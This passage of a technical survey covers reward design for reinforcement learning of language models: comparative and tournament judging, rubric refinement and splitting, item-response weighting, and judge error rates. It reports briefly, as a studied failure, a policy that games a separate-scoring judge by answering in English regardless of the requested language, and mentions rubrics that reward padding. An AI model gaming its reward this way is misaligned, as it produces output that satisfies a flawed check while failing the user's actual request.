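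Their method first checks every final answer, then shows the judge only the correct ones. The judge sorts these into tiers, and answers of equal quality share a tier. If *K* answers are correct, the ranking reward for answer *i* is

$$r_{\text{rank},i}=\frac{b_i+\tfrac12 c_i}{K-1}-\frac12$$

where *b<sub>i</sub>* is the number of correct answers in lower tiers and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the number of other answers in the same tier. Suppose the judge puts A first, B and C together in second place, and D last. Their ranking rewards are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Each also gets 1 for being correct, for totals of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while a wrong answer gets 0. The worst correct answer therefore still beats every wrong one. If all the correct answers share a tier, the ranking adds nothing.

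Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with groups of eight and measured how often its answers were both correct and consistent with its own reasoning. The average over five benchmarks was 47.4 percent when the reward depended only on the final answer, 52.3 percent when a judge also scored each answer's reasoning separately, and 54.7 percent with the ranking. Results varied by only 1.5 points across this and three other ways of turning the tiers into rewards.

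The 2.4-point gain over separate scoring may not come entirely from reading the answers together, because the ranking covered only correct answers, while the separate scores also covered wrong ones, including those with plausible reasoning. This difference also makes a consistency test harder to interpret. The team recomputed the rewards for 500 groups four times, and the variance between repeats was 0.016 for the ranking and 0.026 for separate scores. But wrong answers always get a ranking reward of zero, which lowers the ranking's average variance.

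Allowing ties also gives only limited protection. If all eight answers are correct and the judge puts seven in the top tier and one below, the ranking rewards are +0.07 and −0.50. GRPO divides these by their standard deviation, which gives advantages of +0.38 and −2.65, the same as for any group with seven equal scores and one lower score.

### A judge trained to rank translations

In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge specifically to compare translations. Their Group Relative Reward Model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, reads a source text and up to four translations. It writes a comparison, ranks the translations and then gives each one a score that must agree with the ranking. They trained it first on about 18,800 groups annotated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it mainly for ordering pairs correctly.

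In the team's tests, scores bunched at the top when models scored each translation separately. Across seven test sets, DeepSeek-R1 gave the maximum score to 19–47 percent of translations when it read each one alone, and to 3–13 percent when it read the group together. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the range fell from 28–64 percent to 22–40 percent.

Reading all the answers in a group together also improved the rankings. The table shows the share of pairs that each judge ranked correctly. The challenge set contains idioms, slang and technical terms, and pairs a human expert's translation with one from a weaker model.

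| Judge | Average, read alone | Average, read together | Challenge set, read alone | Challenge set, read together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.2% | 70.1% | 51.3% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7% | 67.7% | 47.2% | 81.8% |
| Trained 7B judge | 48.6% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 73.9% |

This measure counts a tie as an error unless the reference also has a tie. Many of DeepSeek-R1's errors may have been ties, so its 47.2 percent doesn't mean that it preferred the weaker translation more than half the time. Another baseline supports this reading. A reward model that scored translations separately, but learned from pairwise preferences and gave finely graded scores, averaged 62.1 percent, close to the trained group judge's 64.4 percent. On the challenge set, however, it reached only 58.8 percent against the judge's 73.9 percent, so reading translations together seems to help most when the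 errors are subtle.

The team then used the group judge to train a translation policy with four translations per prompt. On translation from English into seven other languages, the policy's score from an independent judge rose from 65.7 to 83.9. Training with the 7B judge that scores each translation separately reduced the score to 8.2, because the policy learned to answer in English whatever language the prompt requested. Separate scoring does not always cause this failure. Training with BLEURT, an older metric that compares each translation separately with a human one, raised the score to 82.0, so a reliable reference translation prevented the failure almost as well as the group judge did.

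During training, the separate judge's rewards soon flattened near the maximum, while the group judge's rewards kept varying. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the group judge remained informative. But scores based on a translation's standing in its group can keep varying however good or bad the group is, so the translation results are better evidence of that.

### How examiners compare scripts

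Comparative judging of people's work is much older. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modeled a person's impression of an object as its true value plus random variation. In the simplest case, if each impression has a standard deviation of σ, the chance that a person judges *a* to be better than *b* is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{q_a-q_b}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

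where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Given enough comparisons, one can work backward from the win rates to a scale of quality, even if nobody ever assigns a mark.

Exam researchers use direct comparison to grade essays and other work that is hard to mark consistently. Each judge decides which of two scripts is better, and software combines many decisions into a scale. One advantage is that a judge's severity cancels out, because a harsh judge is harsh on both scripts. This matters less for GRPO, because subtracting the group mean already removes a judge's overall severity.

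Alastair Pollitt's *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2012) describes a way to use fewer comparisons. After a few rounds, the software pairs scripts whose estimated quality is similar, because a comparison that either script could win is more informative than one with an obvious result. Studies of the method have reported very high reliability.

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment challenged such figures in *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015). In his simulations, adaptive pairing could produce a high reliability coefficient even when the verdicts were random. Suppose a mediocre script wins its first comparisons by luck. The software then pairs it with other apparent winners, some of which were also lucky, so it can win half of these comparisons and keep its high position. The software seldom pairs it with the low-ranked scripts that would expose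 the mistake. The estimates spread out, and the usual coefficient counts this spread as real differences in quality. A safer check is to have two separate groups of judges each build a scale, then measure how well the scales agree.

A knockout tournament has a similar weakness, because a report that wins by mistake gets more chances to score. Developers could check for this by correlating the points from separate tournaments on the same group, but high agreement would not rule out a bias that the judge repeats every time.

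### Order, cycles and equal answers

A judge may favor whichever answer it reads first, which creates a bias if the training code always puts the same answer first. Tournament-GRPO shuffles the reports before every round to turn this bias into noise. Asking for each comparison in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as a tie removes more of the effect, but it raises the number of calls for a group of eight from 28 to 56. Shuffling doesn't help with preferences for features of the answers, such as length. Landesberg cites research in which side-by-side comparison amplified a judge's biases.

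Verdicts can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This happens a quarter of the time when a judge chooses at random among three answers, and eight equally good answers would produce 14 cycles on average. Win rates handle an isolated cycle well, because each of the three answers wins once and gets the same reward. A knockout tournament picks one of them as the winner, depending on the draw. A judge that ranks the whole group in one call can't produce a cycle within that ranking, but it may give a different order the next time.

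Near the ceiling, the more serious problem is that a comparison may force a choice between equally good answers. In a single knockout among eight reports, GRPO gives one an advantage of +2.02, one +1.07, two +0.12 and four −0.83, even if all eight are word-for-word copies. Repeating the tournament shrinks the differences between equally good reports' totals, relative to the number of rounds, but the reward formula rescales any remaining difference to the full range.

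Letting the judge declare ties, as Jia and colleagues do, addresses this only if the judge uses the option. In Landesberg's audit, GPT-5 was allowed to call ties but did so for only 3.9 percent of pairs, while the reference scores in the main dataset tied four times as often. The rest of the training procedure also has to account for ties, for example by centering the rewards without dividing by their spread.

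### Keeping an absolute standard

Relative rewards can't show whether a policy is improving, so Yang and colleagues don't use tournament rewards to decide when training has converged. The best answer in a group gets a high reward even when the whole group is poor, a limitation acknowledged in the work on translation.

Jia and colleagues' design suggests a remedy for rubrics: scoring every answer first and comparing only those with full marks. In the bicarbonate rubric, the best score below 1.0 is 0.943, for an answer that fails only the optional criterion. If the ranking reward among the full-mark answers ran from −0.05 to +0.05, even the lowest-ranked would total 0.95, so no comparison could outweigh a criterion. If every answer in a group had full marks, centering alone would then produce a small update, but dividing by the standard deviation as well would make it full-sized again.

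Another objection is that comparison discards useful detail. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a pairwise verdict combines all the criteria into one decision and doesn't show which aspects of an answer are right or wrong. For eight answers and seven criteria, judging each answer on each criterion produces 56 labels, while comparing all pairs produces 28 verdicts without explanations.

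Separate labels also allow the use of a judge that needs little compute. Xie and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability that an answer satisfies a criterion from the internal activations of Qwen3-1.7B. Training a policy with this judge raised its rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts produced a score of 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time.

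Because the small judge outputs probabilities instead of yes or no, it would rarely give two answers the same score. But it was trained on GPT-4o's yes/no labels, so a score of 0.99 instead of 0.97 may only reflect greater confidence that the answer passes. The experiment doesn't show whether such differences identify the better of two answers that both satisfy the criterion.

Separate labels are most useful when answers fail different criteria. If all eight answers satisfy all seven criteria, the 56 labels are identical and don't show which answer is best. A direct comparison may still find a difference, but the verdict alone doesn't show what the difference was or whether the rubric's author would care about it.

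## Adding rubric criteria that separate excellent answers

A direct comparison can show that one of two full-mark answers is better without showing why. If a developer can describe the difference, they can add it to the rubric as a criterion. The judge can then check each answer for it separately, and the score stays absolute.

### How much one criterion reveals

The item response model that Choi and colleagues applied to judges also shows how little an easy criterion reveals. On its logistic curve, the pass rate *P* rises with an answer's quality *z* at a rate of *aP*(1−*P*), where *a* is the criterion's sharpness, so the information is

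$$I=\frac{(dP/dz)^2}{P(1-P)}=\frac{\big(aP(1-P)\big)^2}{P(1-P)}=a^2P(1-P)$$

This measure compares how quickly the pass rate changes with answer quality to how much the verdict varies by chance. It is highest when half the answers pass.

| Pass rate | Information | Criteria needed to match one at 0.50 | Chance that all eight answers pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25*a*² | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.09*a*² | 2.8 | 43% |
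| 0.95 | 0.0475*a*² | 5.3 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099*a*² | 25 | 92% |

The factor *P*(1−*P*) also affects how much a criterion contributes to the score differences GRPO learns from. If verdicts are independent, a criterion with weight *w* adds *w*²*P*(1−*P*) to the variance of the weighted score. The ratio of 25 assumes a logistic curve. With a cumulative normal curve, information falls only about ninefold between pass rates of 0.50 and 0.99.

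Testing specialists respond to a ceiling by writing harder items. *Improved responsiveness and reduced sample size requirements of PROMIS physical function scales* reports that more than 20 percent of a group of arthritis patients had the best possible score on a standard disability questionnaire. In *Development and assessment of floor and ceiling items for the PROMIS physical function item bank*, Bruce, Fries and colleagues (2013) wrote new questions for the top of the scale in PROMIS, a set of question banks from the US National Institutes of Health. They had people with high physical ability assess the questions' clarity, importance and relevance.

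Items written to be harder don't always turn out harder. *Using item response theory to enrich and expand the PROMIS® pediatric self report banks* describes six new questions on children's physical functioning that were no harder than the existing ones. The paper suggests that high ability may not lie on a single scale, since one child may run long distances while another cycles and hikes. Answers may also be excellent in different ways, in which case a harder rubric criterion favors one kind of excellence over another.

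### Contrasting the two best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward needs to be most accurate among the best answers. They begin with the policy that best balances reward against drift from the original policy. This policy multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, where *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the drift penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

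Their theorem measures true quality on a scale where the starting policy's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A function *f* turns true quality into the score used in training, and the scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average true quality after training is then

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,\omega(u)\,du,\qquad \omega(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

where *u* is a score, *g*(*u*) is the true quality of the answer that received it, and ω(*u*) is the weight that training gives to that score. The amount of drift is the same for every such *f*, so errors in scoring affect only what the policy gains from that drift. The factor *e*<sup>*u*/β</sup> makes errors at the top far more costly. With β at 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries 63 percent of the weight and the bottom half carries 0.7 percent.

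Suppose a judge reverses the order of the top tenth of answers but scores the rest correctly. With β at 0.1, average quality falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. With β at 0.01, which lets the policy move much further, average quality falls from 0.99 to 0.91, because training concentrates on answers that the judge wrongly ranks as the best. Reversing the bottom tenth has almost no effect in either case.

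The theorem is less decisive for a rubric near its ceiling, because it assumes that scores never tie and a saturated rubric mostly produces ties. If a judge gave the whole top tenth the same score, strong training would lead to an average quality of about 0.95, which is better than a reversed order would give. Measuring quality by position also assumes that the best answers differ in quality. If they are nearly equal in substance, as on prompt B, ordering them wrongly does little harm.

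Zhang and colleagues' method refines a rubric in rounds:

1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt alone.
2. A judge scores a pool of answers from other, stronger models with the current rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the two highest-scoring answers, identifies what distinguishes them, and adds or revises criteria accordingly.
4. The next round scores the pool again with the new rubric.

The answers come from stronger models because the policy seldom writes excellent ones. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer called for. The instructions for the initial rubric also suggest that a model should fail about half the criteria, the rate at which the information formula peaks.

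The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini to check answers against the criteria. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse pairs came from a pool of 16 answers by several leading models. PRBench, like HealthBench, uses criteria written by experts.

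| Rubric used in training | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench-Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Refined on one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| Refined on four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

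In longer runs, policies trained with the initial rubric, or with one refined on a single pair, soon peaked, then declined. Those trained with the most refined rubrics held their gains for much longer. Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gave a health win rate of 25.8 percent, which was higher than the initial rubric's but lower than the fully refined one's.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that a mismatch between two models' preferences wouldn't obscure the effect of refinement. The win rates therefore measure how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences, which people may not share. The gains of 17 percent on HealthBench and 12 percent on PRBench are better evidence of real improvement. Even so, the best health policy lost about two thirds of its comparisons with Qwen3-8B, so these policies had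 much room to improve.

The team also tested the rubrics on pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, their sample of high-quality answers. The initial rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 40.3 percent of the pairs. The rubric refined on four great pairs agreed on 49.2 percent, and adding diversity gave 47.9 percent. On pairs from the weaker base model, the same refinements raised agreement from 66.2 percent to 68.9 and 69.8 percent. Refinement therefore raised agreement most on the high-quality answers, as intended. But ties count as errors, so a rubric that broke ties at random would also have raised agreement.

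### Splitting a criterion that every answer meets

*RuACT* (2026) addresses criteria that have stopped separating answers during training. When Qwen3-4B was trained on medical questions with eight answers each, all eight answers met a given criterion in 35.7 percent of cases, and none met it in another 25.2 percent. Changing the weight of such a criterion can't help, because the criterion adds the same amount to every answer's score and centering removes that amount.

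For a criterion that every answer meets, a language model proposes up to five narrower ones, called children. It sees only the prompt and the original criterion. The judge applies the children to the eight answers, and the training code keeps up to three on which the verdicts differ. If too few qualify, the model gets feedback and one more attempt. When *m* children survive, an answer that meets *h* of them earns

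$$\frac{w}{W}\left[\frac12\,c+\frac12\cdot\frac{h}{m}\right]$$

where *w* is the original criterion's weight, *W* the total weight of the rubric, and *c* is 1 if the answer meets the original criterion. Sharing the weight keeps a criterion from gaining importance merely because it has been split.

In the bicarbonate rubric, "explains why the first correction is only partial" has a weight of 0.7 out of 5.3. Its children might be "names a specific danger of full correction" and "explains how a smaller dose reduces that danger". An answer that meets the original criterion and both children still scores 1.0, but one that misses only the second child scores 0.967. Adding children makes a coarse scale finer, but it doesn't add topics that the rubric leaves out, such as measuring the blood gases again.

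The table shows average scores on four medical and scientific benchmarks. The full method also handles criteria that no answer meets. It shows them to a copy of the policy and trains the policy to imitate the copy's word choices.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0 | 56.5 |
| GRPO with split criteria | 47.0 | 57.3 |
| Full RuACT | 47.2 | 59.1 |

Splitting criteria accounts for most of the gain for the smaller model but less than a third of it for the larger one. On the two medical benchmarks, it averaged 47.1 with Qwen3-4B, slightly below the 47.8 from DAPO-style sampling, which replaces groups whose total scores are tied. Every method used the same single random seed, so differences this small may not be reliable.

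RuACT also tested whether the new differences reflect quality. It scored 300 fresh groups of answers and compared the resulting rankings with those of an independent LLM judge, giving half credit for tied scores. As a control, it shuffled the child criteria so that they no longer matched the original criteria.

| Scoring | Pairs with different scores | Agreement with the independent judge |
|---|---|---|
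| Original criteria | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With matching children | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled children | 90.4% | 53.6% |

The shuffled children separated the most answers and agreed least with the judge. A developer who chose criteria only by how often they separate answers would have picked the worst of the three. The matching children improved on the original rubric by only 3 percentage points.

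New criteria also become less likely to separate answers as training proceeds. The share of proposed child criteria that all eight answers already met rose from 43 to 54 percent, so a developer has to keep writing harder ones.

### Weighting criteria by what their verdicts reveal

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) keep the criteria but change how the judge's verdicts become a score. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, treats a rubric like an exam. A small network predicts from each criterion's text how difficult it is and how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. The network continues to train on the judge's verdicts as the policy changes. An answer's reward is the quality level that best explains its passes and failures across the rubric, pulled slightly toward the average.

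Two answers with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards. The team proves that, for detecting small differences in quality, the best weight for criterion *j* is proportional to

$$\frac{a_j\,\phi(u_j)}{P_j(1-P_j)},\qquad u_j=a_j(z-b_j)$$

where φ is the normal density, and *a<sub>j</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>* are the criterion's sharpness and difficulty. Because this depends on *z*, no fixed set of weights is best at every level of quality if the criteria differ. The proof assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality and that verdicts are independent once that quality is known.

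With Qwen3.5-4B, the method raised the average share of criteria satisfied on four datasets by 1.7 percentage points over GRPO. With two other models, the changes were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each figure comes from one training run. The trained models wrote shorter answers, so the gain didn't come from padding. The method can also reduce the amount of judging. When the judge checked only the half of the criteria expected to be most informative, the average stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric.

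Rubric Response Theory reduced the number of tied pairs by 2 to 58 percent, depending on the model and dataset. But it can't separate answers that received the same verdict on every criterion, as full-mark answers do. In the paper's data, 52 to 80 percent of criteria had the same verdict for all eight answers in a group.

Another drawback of the formula is that it magnifies the judge's mistakes on criteria that an answer is very likely to pass. Among equally sharp criteria, one that an answer should pass 99 percent of the time gets about 1.7 times the weight of one it should pass half the time. The extra weight is reasonable if the failure is real, since a strong answer rarely misses an easy requirement, but it also increases the penalty when the judge is wrong. Yazdani and colleagues tried to allow for such mistakes by capping the pass probability below 1, but this variant predicted verdicts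 slightly less well.

They also added artificial errors to the verdicts to see which scoring method's advantages stayed closest to the error-free ones. Rubric Response Theory did better when the errors affected only some criteria. A simple count of satisfied criteria did slightly better when errors affected all criteria equally, or when the judge was lenient toward longer answers.

### False disagreements

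A rule that keeps any criterion on which the answers disagree will also keep some on which only the judge's mistakes differ. If all eight answers meet a criterion and each verdict has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one false failure is

$$1-0.98^8\approx 0.15$$

RuACT may test five children for each of three criteria. If every answer met all 15, there would be a 91 percent chance that at least one child showed a false disagreement. The rule removes children with unanimous verdicts, so those with false disagreements make up a larger share of the rest. About 64 percent of the children in RuACT's training received unanimous verdicts. If its judge had made random errors 2 percent of the time, roughly three in ten of the remaining children would have shown false disagreements.

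That estimate depends heavily on the judge. Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repeat its verdicts and found that 1.27 percent differed from the consensus, which would lower the 15 percent to about 10. The RuACT team also used one set of answers to select child criteria and another to test them. The child criteria still separated the new answers much more than the original criteria did, so many of the differences they detected were repeatable.

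Most random false disagreements involve exactly one failed answer (93 percent of them in the example with a 2 percent error rate). Requiring at least two passes and two failures would reduce the chance of admitting the criterion from 15 to 1 percent, but it would also reject a criterion that correctly identifies a single better or worse answer. Asking the judge again about the one answer that differs takes only one more call and keeps more real differences.

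Both checks miss errors that the judge makes repeatedly. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that a judge had passed on a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied the criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82 percent of the cases where it had passed the original, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 70 percent. A narrow criterion helps little if the judge rewards a vague mention of the topic. Fan and Yoon accept a revised criterion only if it improves agreement with reference judgments on separate cases.

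Other teams restrict which criteria can enter the rubric. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adds a criterion only when the rubric fails to distinguish two answers and the model can identify and verify a concrete failure. *EvoRubric* (2026) warns that a criterion can separate answers by imposing an unsupported requirement, so it checks validity separately and favors sets of criteria whose scores agree with one another.

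Removing easy criteria is another option. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, drops criteria that nearly every group passes. This also removes the false failures on those criteria, but the policy then loses no reward if it stops meeting them. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) keeps basic requirements even if they don't distinguish between any two answers. In the bicarbonate rubric, the warning about overcorrection should stay no matter how many answers include it.

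### When the authors can't tell the best answers apart

All these methods need a person or model that can tell which of two excellent answers is better. Any two answers differ in some way, so a model prompted to find a distinguishing feature will nearly always find one. Suppose only one of two full-mark bicarbonate answers mentions checking the patient's potassium. A physician could judge whether that improves the advice, but a model without a physician's knowledge might add a criterion for it just because one answer contains it. Repeating this would fill the rubric with rewards for extra content, the kind of imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues linked to longer, less accurate answers.

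*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty especially clearly. Its system, RACE, trains one model both to answer prompts and to write rubrics. When a group's scores are nearly equal, RACE checks whether the answers differ in wording and meaning. If they do, it treats the rubric as having failed and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It then rewards new rubrics for separating those two answers in the same order.

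The order of each stored pair comes from the rubric that gave its two answers equal or nearly equal scores. In an exact tie, a fixed rule decides which answer counts as better, and a new rubric receives the full reward for placing that answer 0.05 ahead. Two answers can also differ in wording without differing in quality. Chen and colleagues report better average results than a system that alternates between training the policy and the rubric on a fixed schedule, and better discrimination on two benchmarks for judges. Those results support the method as a whole, but they don't show that the stored pairs were in the right order.

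Experts also disagree about good work. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. On average, two experts agreed on 71.4 percent of the pairs. A model trained on these preferences to write rubrics chose the preferred report 65.7 percent of the time. The pairs were not limited to excellent reports, and experts might well agree less often on those.

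Evidence on whether generated rubrics match human judgment is mixed. In a test of 100 pairs from *RubricBench* (2026), Gemini picked the better answer 83 percent of the time with a rubric written by people and 54 percent with one written by a model. People using the generated rubrics reached only 61 percent, so the rubrics were a large part of the problem. The three financial analysts in *FinAutoRubric* (2026) preferred its generated rubrics to experts' rubrics in a blind review, and some of the experts' rubrics contained confirmed errors. However, the analysts' preference doesn't show that the generated rubrics rank the best answers correctly.

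Common tests of generated rubrics use much easier distinctions than those among strong answers. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes tests that compare generated rubrics or their scores with those of experts. Another test, from *RubricRAG* (2026), checks whether a rubric scores physicians' answers above deliberately poor ones. A rubric could pass this test and still give every strong answer full marks. *Rubricon* (2026) calls the missing property "headroom", meaning that a rubric should still detect differences in quality among answers from future, more capable models.

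The most direct evidence near the top of the quality range is still the agreement measured in *Chasing the Tail* and *RuACT*. Both used an LLM judge as the reference and answers from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *RuACT* states that its quality scores are not expert ground truth. Neither paper tests answers that are beyond the rubric author's ability to evaluate. A new criterion could reliably separate such answers for reasons unrelated to quality.
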